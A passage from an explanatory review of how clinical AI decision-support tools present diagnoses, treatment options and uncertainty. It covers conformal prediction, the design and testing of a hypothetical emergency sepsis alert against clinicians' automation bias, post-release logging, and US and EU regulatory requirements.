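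The researchers counted a patient as at risk of a poor diagnosis if, within 14 days, the patient's diagnosis changed or the patient needed unscheduled care or died. They also counted ward patients who unexpectedly went to intensive care on the first day. In each group, 18% of patients met these criteria (adjusted odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.3).

That result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Hautz and colleagues designed the trial to detect a drop of five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Their measure also picked up much besides diagnostic error. A detailed review of 50 patients who met it found a missed opportunity in only 54%. The doctors saw the list after taking the history, when many probably already had a diagnosis in mind. Still, this trial is the best evidence from live care, and it gives a buyer no reason to expect a list to help unselected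 emergency patients.

A poorly ordered list may do harm. In *Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system*, 102 medical students diagnosed three written rheumatology cases, and half of the students used an app called Ada. In the third case, the app listed the right diagnosis 51% of the time but ranked it first only 4% of the time. Students with the app put the right diagnosis first in 20% of attempts, compared with 35% for those without it. In the first case, students with the app did better (47% against 37%), but overall the study found no significant benefit from using it.

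Showing probabilities for several diagnoses has worked better with skin lesions. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared three forms of output from an AI image reader: a probability for every possible diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and a set of similar images. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* reports that the 2020 study had 302 readers from 41 countries, and that the full set of probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77%, while the probability of malignancy alone did not improve it.

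A figure for malignancy gave the readers only part of what they needed, because they had to name the specific disease. None of the three forms of advice gave just one named diagnosis, so the study can't show that giving several diagnoses is better than giving one. It also found that a faulty AI misled readers at every skill level, including experts.

### Treatment options in complex sepsis

Treatments differ from diagnoses in that several can be acceptable, and the doctor can adjust or combine them. Sivaraman's group had earlier watched intensive-care clinicians "negotiate" with AI advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) then tested how many options to show, in a larger experiment with 228 US critical care physicians. Each physician judged four to six written cases, drawn from six real patients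 with complicated sepsis, and chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five experts had already rated every combination without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the panel's top rating for that patient.

Each physician saw one type of advice, with one case left unaided for comparison:

| Display | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the display |
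|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only significant difference was between showing one recommendation and showing options to avoid (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002). One recommendation also did better than no AI (p = 0.077) and options to consider (p = 0.14), but these differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that one recommendation helps, and it provides no evidence that several options help more.

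#### How a weak recommendation led to better plans

Physicians who saw one recommendation did much better than the recommendation. Many of them used it as a starting point and moved one step away on a grid of treatment choices, with fluids on one axis and blood-pressure drugs on the other. Sivaraman and colleagues called a plan "adjacent" if it matched the recommendation on one axis and differed by one step on the other, for example the same amount of fluid with one drug instead of none.

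When the recommendation was poor, 39% of decisions were adjacent plans, compared with 26% among unaided physicians, and adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. When the recommendation was good, 21% of decisions were adjacent plans, compared with 49% among unaided physicians.

In one case, a woman with a kidney infection arrived with a blood pressure of 71/53. The AI's model had no option for a conditional plan, such as giving fluid and starting a drug only if her blood pressure didn't respond. Yet physicians who saw its recommendation chose a conditional plan 24 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. An accept-or-reject log would record every physician who saw the advice and chose a conditional plan as having rejected it, which is another reason to offer "revise" as a response.

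The explanation is plausible, but Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data, and the rise from 26% to 39% could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The finding also depends on where the best treatment lay relative to the recommendation in six cases. If a recommendation is wrong about both the fluid and the drugs, moving one step away from it will often lead to another poor plan.

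#### Why more options did not help

The options to consider always included the recommended treatment, so the longer display only added alternatives to it. These alternatives were no better than the recommended treatment, as the last column of the table shows, and the options often conflicted. One physician wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." These physicians already knew that the case was difficult, and the list left them to resolve the difficulty themselves.

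When the display listing options to avoid warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Twenty-three participants said they would rather be told what to do than what not to do.

A single recommendation can also make physicians think of options that aren't on the screen. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case or reassess it, and five of the seven had seen only one recommendation. Similarly, in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians thought aloud as they worked through sepsis cases, and "considering alternatives" was one of the ways AI information influenced them.

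### One alternative drug or several

A trial of prompts in a record system suggests the opposite. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) gave 402 US primary care physicians two written cases. In one, a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. In the other, a patient with hip arthritis was due for referral to a surgeon, and the alternative was to try an anti-inflammatory as well.

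Physicians chose an alternative in 62% of decisions when they saw two or more and in 44% when they saw one. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30).

Part of this could be arithmetic, since a physician who clicks at random will pick an alternative more often when there are more of them. The back-pain case allows a check:

| Anti-inflammatory drugs offered | Chose one of them | Expected from random clicking |
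|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 55.2% | 67% |
| 3 | 58.8% | 75% |
| 4 | 55.2% | 80% |

The observed rate jumped by 25 percentage points with the second drug and then stayed level. Random clicking would have produced a smaller jump followed by a continued rise, so it can't be the main explanation. The rise in the hip case was smaller, from 57.5% to 67.8%, and random clicking could explain a larger share of it.

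In a well-known 1995 experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, a second alternative made physicians more likely to stay with the existing plan. In their hip case, the share choosing an alternative fell from 47% when physicians were offered one to 28% when they were offered two. Altinger and colleagues updated that case and found the opposite, and an earlier attempt to repeat the 1995 result had also failed. Designers should no longer rely on the 1995 result as a reason to hide a second option.

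RheumNow's press release *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making?* (2025) overstates the trial's results when it calls two or so alternatives a "sweet spot" and says that they led to better decisions. Three and four alternatives did about as well as two, so the trial found no point at which more became harmful. The researchers also wrote the cases so that both staying with the plan and changing it were reasonable, so they measured how often physicians switched, not how often they were right.

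The two treatment experiments are compatible because their lists contained different kinds of options. In the back-pain case, the alternatives were all anti-inflammatories with similar risks, so the physician's only important decision was whether to prescribe an opioid or an anti-inflammatory. Listing a second anti-inflammatory probably made that type of drug look like the recommended choice. The sepsis options conflicted with one another, and most were poor. Listing several similar, suitable options can therefore encourage a change that the designer already knows is sensible, but it is much less useful when nobody knows which option is right.

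### Letting the case decide the length

In most of these studies, the designer limited the list to a few entries in advance. Conformal prediction instead varies the list's length from patient to patient, so that it contains the right diagnosis for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. An easy case may get one diagnosis and a hard case five. The method works with almost any model that scores each diagnosis, even if the scores are poorly calibrated.

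A common version has four steps:

1. Take past patients whose diagnosis is known and whose records the developer did not use to train the model.
2. Note the probability that the model gave to each patient's correct diagnosis.
3. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest. With *n* patients and a target rate *r*, the cut-off is the probability in place (*n* + 1) × *r*, rounded up.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose probability reaches the cut-off.

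Suppose a hospital has nine past patients with chest pain, and the model gave their correct diagnoses 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 40%, 15% and 5%. For a target of 80%, the cut-off is in place 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 15%. For 90%, it is in place 9, which is 5%. The method then produces these lists for two new patients:

| | Man with pain spreading to his back | Woman with less clear findings |
|---|---|---|
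| Heart attack | 80% | 35% |
| Aortic dissection | 12% | 10% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) | 4% | 30% |
| Pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) | 3% | 21% |
| Pneumonia | 1% | 4% |
| **List at 80%** | Heart attack | Heart attack, embolism, pericarditis |
| **List at 90%** | Heart attack, dissection | All except pneumonia |

The rule works because a new patient who resembles the nine old ones is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The list contains his true diagnosis whenever he falls in the first eight places, which happens 80% of the time. A higher target means longer lists, which *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes as hedging by offering more options. At 95%, the cut-off would be in place 10, but there are only nine past patients, so the list must include every diagnosis to guarantee that target.

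#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 80% is an average over patients, so, like a calibrated probability, it can be inaccurate for a subgroup or at a new hospital. The man's list at 80% contains only an incorrect diagnosis, "heart attack".

Average coverage also doesn't guarantee coverage of any particular diagnosis. If one chest-pain patient in 100 has a torn aorta, lists that never mention it can still include the correct diagnosis 99% of the time. A developer can set a separate target for each disease, as *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) did with 90% for Parkinson's disease and 95% for the rarer conditions that resemble it. But a method can easily meet such a target without being useful. One method in that study put Parkinson's disease on every list, so it achieved 100% coverage for the disease but never ruled it out.

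Rare, dangerous conditions also provide too few cases to check the guarantee. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a method that applies the guarantee to severe errors and tests it on three kinds of medical image. The method could certify a 5% limit on such errors for COVID-19 and skin-lesion images, but not a 1% limit for any of the three. The 1% limit is hard to certify because, by a rough calculation, it takes about 300 severe cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

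Small samples are a problem for the basic method as well. The promised 80% is also an average over all the sets of past patients the hospital might have used. With nine patients, there is about a one-in-five chance that the cut-off gives a true rate below 70%. With 999, the true rate would almost always be between 77% and 83%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few cases because the guarantee, as usually stated, holds for a sample of any size.

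Conformal prediction gives no accuracy guarantee for one-item lists as a group, according to *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025). These lists are often more accurate than the rest, but that depends on the underlying model. A doctor is still likely to treat a one-item list as the tool's most certain answer.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a right answer. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) compared automatic measures of whether a written X-ray report is acceptable with radiologists' judgement. One commonly used measure showed no positive agreement with the radiologists. A list of reports could therefore meet a 90% target on that measure without including any report that a radiologist would sign.

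*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal prediction's lists of possible classes with the opinions of several experts. The lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. Some extra entries are legitimate, however. An abstract in the Digital Pathology Association's *PV26 Schedule of Events* (2026) describes 56 skin samples on which pathologists had split three to two. The tool's list included the minority's diagnosis for 64% of them.

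#### Trials with people

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared conformal lists with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The participants, who were not clinicians, did three labelling tasks. They were more accurate with the conformal lists on all three, with medium effect sizes of 0.4 to 0.7. Fixed-length lists improved accuracy over no list on only two of the tasks. The conformal lists were shorter on average, and their length also showed how uncertain the model was. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences helped.

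This is encouraging, but the participants had no medical knowledge to bring to the list. A doctor may have information that the model lacks, and it isn't obvious how to combine it with a set of diagnoses without probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that the best way for a person to use such a set is "underdefined". Some systems avoid the question by making experts choose from the list, a design that *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends to several experts. In a clinic, that would be dangerous because a doctor who rightly suspected a torn aorta couldn't enter it if the list left it out.

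### Rules for a useful list

None of the studies above tested all of the following rules together, so they are judgements from separate pieces of evidence.

#### Length

Showing two or three diagnoses is a reasonable default, with the rest available on a click. In the radiology experiment, the correct diagnosis was never ranked third, fourth or fifth. Results may differ for a newer model or another specialty, and a hospital can check by counting how often the correct diagnosis appeared at each rank in a few hundred past cases. Showing a rank that is almost never correct adds reading time for every patient. A hospital with enough past cases can instead use conformal prediction to choose how many diagnoses to show for each patient, provided there is also a maximum.

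For treatments, one recommendation with easy access to the closest alternatives is a better starting point. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting the physician explore other options, but they did not test that design.

The list of diagnoses should end with a line such as "Other causes are possible" or, better, a statement of what the tool cannot assess. It is unknown whether such a line corrects the impression that the list is complete, but a field for adding a diagnosis at least makes it easy for clinicians to enter one the tool left out.

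#### Order

Doctors often adopt the first entry in a list of suggestions, so the order matters more than the number of entries. The most likely diagnosis should normally come first. If the top two are almost equally likely, the screen should show that, because a ranked list looks the same whether the first entry leads by 70 percentage points or by one.

Variants of one condition belong on one line of the list of diagnoses. If three types of heart attack fill the first three places, a torn aorta drops to fourth, and the repetition makes a heart attack look more certain than it is. Grouping also affects treatment choices. Altinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when those treatments were grouped on one line and the preferred treatments were listed separately.

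#### Evidence for and against

Each diagnosis, especially the first, needs at least one finding that supports it and one that doesn't fit. For the woman with the eye melanoma, GPT-4 gave reasons against the four lower entries but none against its leading diagnosis, metastatic carcinoma, which tilted the list in that diagnosis's favor. The physicians in the Everett trial, by contrast, got comments on the evidence for and against every diagnosis, and their answers improved far more often than they got worse.

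Missing information belongs here too. "No scan of the aorta yet" tells the doctor that the evidence against a dissection is simply absent.

#### Dangerous diagnoses

A diagnosis should stay visible even at a low probability if missing it would be disastrous and checking for it is comparatively harmless. As with an alert that holds up an order, the cut-off depends on weighing two harms, in this case the harm of missing the disease against the harm and cost of an unnecessary check. If missing a torn aorta is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the cut-off is about 0.5%. An ordinary ranking would not keep a diagnosis that unlikely in the top three, so it needs a separate place, outside the ranking and any conformal cut-off.

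A tool has to be selective about which alternative diagnoses it shows. If "aortic dissection" appears for every patient with chest pain, staff will stop reading it within weeks. The tool can use a fixed rule to show it only when a finding makes it relevant, such as pain that spreads to the back, and remove it once a scan has ruled it out.

For the man with chest pain, the display might look like this:

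| | For | Against or missing | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Heart attack** | Sudden chest pain, abnormal blood test and electrocardiogram | Pain spreads to the back | Repeat the electrocardiogram and blood test |
| **2. Pulmonary embolism** | Sudden chest pain | No breathlessness recorded | Check blood oxygen |
| **Exclude before blood thinners: aortic dissection** | Sudden pain that spreads to the back; can also damage the heart muscle | No scan of the aorta yet | Scan the aorta |

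The last row shows what the doctor should do and when. If the second entry were just "aortic dissection (12%)", the doctor would have to work that out.

### The harm from one answer and from too many

When the tool shows only one diagnosis, an error can go unchallenged for the whole visit. For example, staff who later see "heart attack" in the record look for evidence about a heart attack, so the mistake becomes harder to notice with each step. Showing a single diagnosis is safest when the tool is very accurate and an error would soon be obvious and easy to reverse.

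Listing too many alternative diagnoses can harm patients by prompting unnecessary tests. Suppose a cautious doctor tests for five listed conditions that the patient doesn't have, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A false alarm can lead to further scans, drugs or procedures that carry their own risks. In an emergency department, the extra tests also delay care for other patients.

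A long list can also fail in the same way as a single answer. If the correct diagnosis is aortic dissection and it is ninth of ten, a busy doctor will probably act on the first entry and never read that far. The vendor can then say the tool mentioned the right diagnosis, and an audit that counts any list containing it as correct will record the case as a success.

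## Combining the choices and testing the result

Researchers have mostly studied the four choices one at a time, but a product needs a setting for each, and settings that work well alone can interfere with each other. Combinations are easier to judge for a specific tool, so this section uses a hypothetical one that warns an emergency department about sepsis.

### A sepsis adviser for an emergency department

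The model recalculates each patient's chance of sepsis whenever new vital signs or test results arrive. The hospital first ran it silently for several months and then established which patients had sepsis. For every 1,000 patients, it found:

| Risk group | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Medium | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Low | 880 | 9 | 1% |

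A doctor in this department sees 20 patients per shift. If only high-risk patients trigger a pop-up, the doctor gets 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 pop-ups per shift, or three every five shifts. Adding the medium-risk group raises this to 2.4 per shift, and more than four in five would be false alarms.

These figures assume one alert per patient. If new results caused the tool to alert three times per patient on average, 2.4 pop-ups would become 7.2. If drug warnings and reminders from other software already interrupt the doctor 12 times per shift, the quietest version of the sepsis adviser brings the total to 12.6 and the noisiest to 19.2.

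The hospital chooses these settings:

| Choice | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| Default visibility | A pop-up with the advice, the main finding behind it and any missing test | A mark in the patient list that opens the same text |
| Response requirement | One click: "treat as sepsis", "checking first" or "another cause more likely" | The same buttons, but optional |
| Uncertainty display | "About 4 in 10 patients with this alert have sepsis" | "About 1 in 10 patients with this mark have sepsis" |
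| Alternative display | One condition to exclude before treatment, with a longer list in a side panel | The longer list, in the opened panel |

Low-risk patients get no mark. If the model lacks the measurements it needs, the patient list shows "not assessed", because doctors could mistake a blank for low risk.

The tool doesn't ask for the doctor's own diagnosis first, because sepsis treatment shouldn't wait. The developer also leaves orders for blood cultures out of the model's inputs. Otherwise the alert would partly repeat the suspicion that led the doctor to order them.

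The weakest part of this design is the medium-risk group, which contains 9 of the 30 patients with sepsis. These patients benefit only if doctors open the mark. Clinicians responded to 4% of Vanderbilt's passive marks about suicide risk and 89% of the TREWS sepsis alerts. Even if doctors read every pop-up, the adviser would draw their attention to about 12 of the 30 septic patients if they opened 4% of the medium-risk marks, and about 20 if they opened 89%.

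The hospital could turn a mark into a pop-up if nobody opens it within an hour. But if doctors leave half the marks unopened, this would add 0.9 pop-ups per shift, more than doubling the adviser's interruptions. Sending the unopened marks to the nurse in charge instead would spare the doctors these extra pop-ups. In a department with 200 patients a day, the nurse would get about nine marks.

### Where the choices conflict

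#### A long list in a pop-up

A patient with low blood pressure and a fast heartbeat may have sepsis, heart failure, internal bleeding or a clot in the lungs. Listing the evidence for and against each takes about 150 words, which take nearly 40 seconds to read. A doctor in the middle of another task will probably close the window before finishing.

Removing all the alternatives would be risky, though, because doctors often treat sepsis with large amounts of intravenous fluid, which can be dangerous for patients with heart failure. The pop-up therefore mentions only the condition that the treatment could make worse: "Heart failure? Check before giving fluids." The other possibilities go in the side panel.

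#### A required reason for doubtful advice

Of the 90 medium-risk alerts, 81 are false, so requiring doctors to give a reason for rejecting them would mostly burden those who were right to do so. As with the blood thinners, it makes more sense to ask for a reason when the doctor orders something dangerous, such as a large volume of fluid for a patient with known heart failure.

#### A probability with only two buttons

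"Accept" and "reject" are poor responses to an estimate of "about 4 in 10", because a doctor can agree with it and still not know whether to start treatment. The "checking first" button gives doctors a response for this case, but it also triggers a reminder, which counts as another interruption. If doctors choose "checking first" for a third of the pop-ups, the reminders add 0.2 interruptions per shift.

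### What earlier research can settle

Published studies offer only limited help with choosing these settings. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of what makes AI advice help or fail, selected from 5,850 screened articles. Each study had at least 30 clinicians or other decision-makers.

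Explanations were the most studied design choice. Of the thirteen studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to do worse when the AI was wrong.

There was much less evidence on the other choices. Two studies tested the effect of showing the AI's certainty. One compared giving advice before and after the clinician's own assessment, and clinicians did better when the advice came first. The factors the review discusses do not include required responses or lists of alternatives.

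Nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how good the clinician is compared with the AI, since a skilled doctor has less to gain from following it and more to lose when it is wrong.

Only two of the 45 studies in the review took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed how clinicians' use of the AI changed over time. Three used language models. Thirteen distinguished correct from incorrect advice, and five measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together. The review excluded 222 articles because they had too few participants, so smaller studies may cover some of the gaps.

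Evidence from tools in routine use is also thin. *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) included only 13 of 10,875 screened records. Seven of the 13 concerned critical care or emergency medicine, which makes them somewhat useful to designers of a sepsis adviser. But the search ended in May 2022, before hospitals began using tools based on ChatGPT and similar models.

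### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

The hospital therefore has to test its own combination of settings, and a single accuracy figure can hide serious harm. Suppose the advice is right in 90% of cases and a new interface changes clinicians' accuracy as follows:

| | Share of cases | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Advice wrong | 10% | 60% | 30% |
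| All cases | 100% | 78% | 84% |

The totals are (0.9 × 80) + (0.1 × 60) = 78 for the old interface and (0.9 × 90) + (0.1 × 30) = 84 for the new one. The new interface looks six points better, although clinicians using it are half as likely to decide correctly when the advice is wrong.

In 1,000 cases, the new interface prevents 90 mistakes when the tool's advice is right and adds 30 when it is wrong. The interface does more harm than good if each added mistake is more than three times as harmful as each one prevented. Total accuracy would fall if the tool were right in less than 75% of cases, which could happen at a hospital with different patients.

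For the sepsis adviser, wrong advice includes failing to warn about a patient with sepsis. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes automation bias as leading people either to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. The test should therefore include patients with sepsis for whom the tool gives no alert. In the invented hospital, they make up 9 of the 30 patients with sepsis, and a doctor who has come to rely on the alerts may be slower to suspect sepsis in them.

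### Building the test

#### Planted errors

If the tool is right in 90% of cases, a clinician who judges 24 of them will see only two or three errors. Suppose the hospital compares two interfaces, with 20 clinicians using each. With two errors per clinician, the measured difference in accuracy on wrong advice could be off by about 22 percentage points either way. With eight errors per clinician, the margin falls to about 11 points. (Both margins are somewhat too narrow, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.)

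The hospital can plant eight errors and then weight the results to match the tool's real error rate. But clinicians who find that a third of the advice is wrong may become more suspicious than they would be at work. A smaller test with a realistic error rate would show whether this changes the results.

The best source of planted errors is the silent run, because it contains mistakes the model made. Errors that researchers invent may be easier to spot.

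#### A group without AI

Suppose clinicians decide correctly in 30% of cases where the AI's advice is wrong. If a similar group without AI gets 60% of the same cases right, the advice probably made decisions much worse. If the unaided group also gets 30%, the cases are just hard. The 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues had no unaided group.

#### Varying one choice at a time

If the hospital adds an uncertainty display and a list of alternatives together, it won't know which one helped, as with the bundled warning signals in Qazi's later trial. A factorial design solves this by testing every combination. With 80 clinicians, 20 could use each of four interfaces. The invented results below are for cases where the advice was wrong:

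| | No alternatives | Two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty display | 40% correct | 55% correct |
| Uncertainty display | 50% correct | 55% correct |

Each column and each row contains 40 clinicians, so the hospital can estimate the average effect of each choice without recruiting a separate group for each. Here, the uncertainty display helps by 10 points on its own but adds nothing when clinicians can also see the alternatives. The hospital might leave the uncertainty display out of the pop-up to save reading time. If it had compared only the plainest interface with the fullest, it would have found a gain of 15 points and attributed it to both features.

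Testing all four choices, with two settings each, requires 16 combinations. A study of 80 clinicians could still compare 40 with 40 on each choice, but it would have only five clinicians per combination, far too few to show how the choices affect one another.

#### Junior and senior staff

The results also need to be analyzed by experience level. In the small experiment that compared fixed and interactive explanations, only the less experienced participants did worse with the interactive version when the advice was wrong. But showing that an interface affects junior and senior staff differently takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. A hospital that can't recruit that many could start with the junior doctors who cover nights, since they may have the least help available when the tool is wrong.

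#### Simulated clinicians

Developers can test many combinations in simulations before they recruit anyone. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) ran 480,000 simulations of psychologists who confirmed, changed or deferred on an AI's assessment of depression and post-traumatic stress. Adding a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%.

The simulated psychologists behind that figure followed rules the researchers had written, so it is not evidence about real psychologists. One rule turns an unlikely override into a confirmation, and it applies more often when overriding takes more effort. This kind of simulation is better for finding slow responses, broken buttons and missing log entries.

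### Measuring confidence as well as decisions

Advice can make clinicians surer of a decision without changing it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten radiology residents. The residents read 112 mammography examinations without AI and rated each breast on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion that guides decisions such as whether to take a biopsy. Four weeks later, they saw the same images with the AI's output and their own earlier answers, and could revise their rating and their confidence in it.

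The residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of 2,230 readings and their BI-RADS category in 9.7%. In 14.6% of readings, they changed only their confidence, so a test that recorded just the diagnosis would have missed those changes.

Most changes in confidence were increases. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. When residents changed only their confidence, they usually said it was because they trusted the AI over their initial judgement (83%), and rarely because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked (6%).

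The changes in category were more useful on balance. About 61% moved closer to the experts' rating and 37% moved further away. Residents also recognised 82.3% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious (BI-RADS 4 or 5), up from 72.0%.

It isn't clear how much of this the AI caused, because no group read the images a second time without it. Residents might have become more confident just from seeing the images and their own answers again, or from another month of training. The study also had no planted errors, and it used expert opinion rather than biopsy results as the standard.

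In the sepsis test, clinicians could rate their confidence from 0 to 100 with each decision. The hospital should compare the ratings for right and wrong decisions, again separating cases where the AI's advice was right from those where it was wrong. Some clinicians should also judge the cases twice without AI, to show the effect of a second look alone. Unjustified confidence matters even when the decision stays the same, because a doctor who is sure of sepsis may cancel a heart scan or hand the patient over to the next shift as a settled case.

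### What to log after release

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists six items that certified US record software had to be able to export as feedback on decision support: the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and the user's comments. These are a useful minimum for the sepsis adviser's log, which also needs the model version, the exact content of the screen, how long it was open and what the patient turned out to have.

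Most signals in such a log have more than one explanation:

| Signal | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors rarely open the medium-risk marks | They have already assessed those patients | They don't notice the marks | Whether assessment or treatment began before the mark appeared |
| Pop-ups close within two seconds | The doctor already knows about the patient's sepsis | Alert fatigue | Closing times for patients without a previous alert |
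| Doctors override more alerts | They are recognising false alarms | They are rejecting correct alerts too | Override rates for correct and false alerts separately |
| Many reasons are identical | The model keeps making the same mistake | Staff are pasting in a stock phrase | A sample of the patients' records |
| Patients with sepsis get antibiotics sooner | The alerts work | Doctors are giving antibiotics to more patients of every kind | Antibiotic use in patients without an infection |

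Measuring outcomes requires particular care because an alert can influence the diagnosis used to judge it. If a doctor accepts a false alert and records "sepsis", the alert will appear correct in the log. Reviewers who can't see the alerts should therefore decide which patients in a sample had sepsis, and the sample should include some patients for whom the tool gave no alert.

Small monthly changes may be due to chance. With 6,000 patients a month, the department would have about 180 high-risk alerts. If 40% are usually correct, the share in a given month could range from 33% to 47% by chance alone. A doctor who works 15 shifts would get about nine of these alerts, too few for a fair comparison with colleagues.

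The hospital can decide before the launch what will lead to a change:

- If fewer than 30% of high-risk alerts are correct in a month, check the data and the model before changing the screen.
- If doctors open less than half of the medium-risk marks within an hour, and most of those patients are still waiting for an assessment, make the marks more visible or send them to someone else.
- If doctors accept false alerts almost as often as correct ones, revise the evidence and alternatives on the screen, then repeat the test with planted errors.
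- If a patient comes to harm after a missed correct alert or after unnecessary treatment, review the case at once, without waiting for a monthly total.

When the hospital changes the display, it can at first use the new version on randomly chosen shifts and keep the old one on the rest. Otherwise, it could mistake changes caused by a new group of junior doctors or a bad flu season for effects of the design.

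### What the rules require

#### Medical device rules in the United States

The current FDA guidance, dated 29 January 2026, explains which decision support software counts as a medical device. It replaced a version issued on 6 January. Its recommendations are not binding, but the underlying law still applies.

Under the guidance, software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician is a device, so the invented adviser falls under the FDA's device rules. The chest-pain tool probably does too, because the FDA also classifies software that uses electrocardiogram reports and blood results to identify possible heart attacks as a device. A better on-screen explanation wouldn't change this, because the FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice.

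Software for less urgent decisions can fall outside the device rules if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, for example, and it must let the clinician independently review the basis for its advice. To meet the latter criterion, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state the intended users and patients
- identify the information the software needs
- describe in plain language how they built and tested it
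- show the relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data.

Facts about the patient belong in the software's output, but the other information can go in the labelling, where a busy clinician may never see it. To avoid overload, the FDA also recommends showing the most relevant information first and making further detail available.

The guidance also affects whether to show alternatives. Software outside the device rules normally offers a list of options. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A diagnostic tool may therefore show one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

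#### US certification of record software

Separate rules cover the record systems in which many of these tools run. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying these systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid reductions in Medicare payments.

According to ONC (2023), a decision support criterion that took effect on 1 January 2025 replaced an older one. The new criterion required support for "source attributes", which include information about how developers built and tested a predictive tool. It also required developers to manage the risks of such tools.

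ONC has now decided to remove both requirements. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. ONC made this decision partly because developers said most clinical users did not engage with the information.

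The people choosing a tool need this information even if clinicians rarely use it. A hospital should now ask in its contract for the training data, the validation results and the groups for which the tool is known to perform poorly. It should also ask for the log, because the remaining feedback requirements cover "evidence-based" interventions, which are a separate category from predictive ones.

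#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with human oversight. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before sale, which is likely for a sepsis adviser. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
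- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system safely.

Hospitals must also assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

The EU AI Act doesn't require a pop-up, a confidence percentage or a list of alternatives. A hard stop that no one could override would be hard to square with Article 14, but an override button alone is weak evidence of real oversight if doctors still follow most of the wrong advice. Results from a test with planted errors would be much stronger evidence.

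The Act as adopted applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so buyers should check the current text before relying on either date in a contract.
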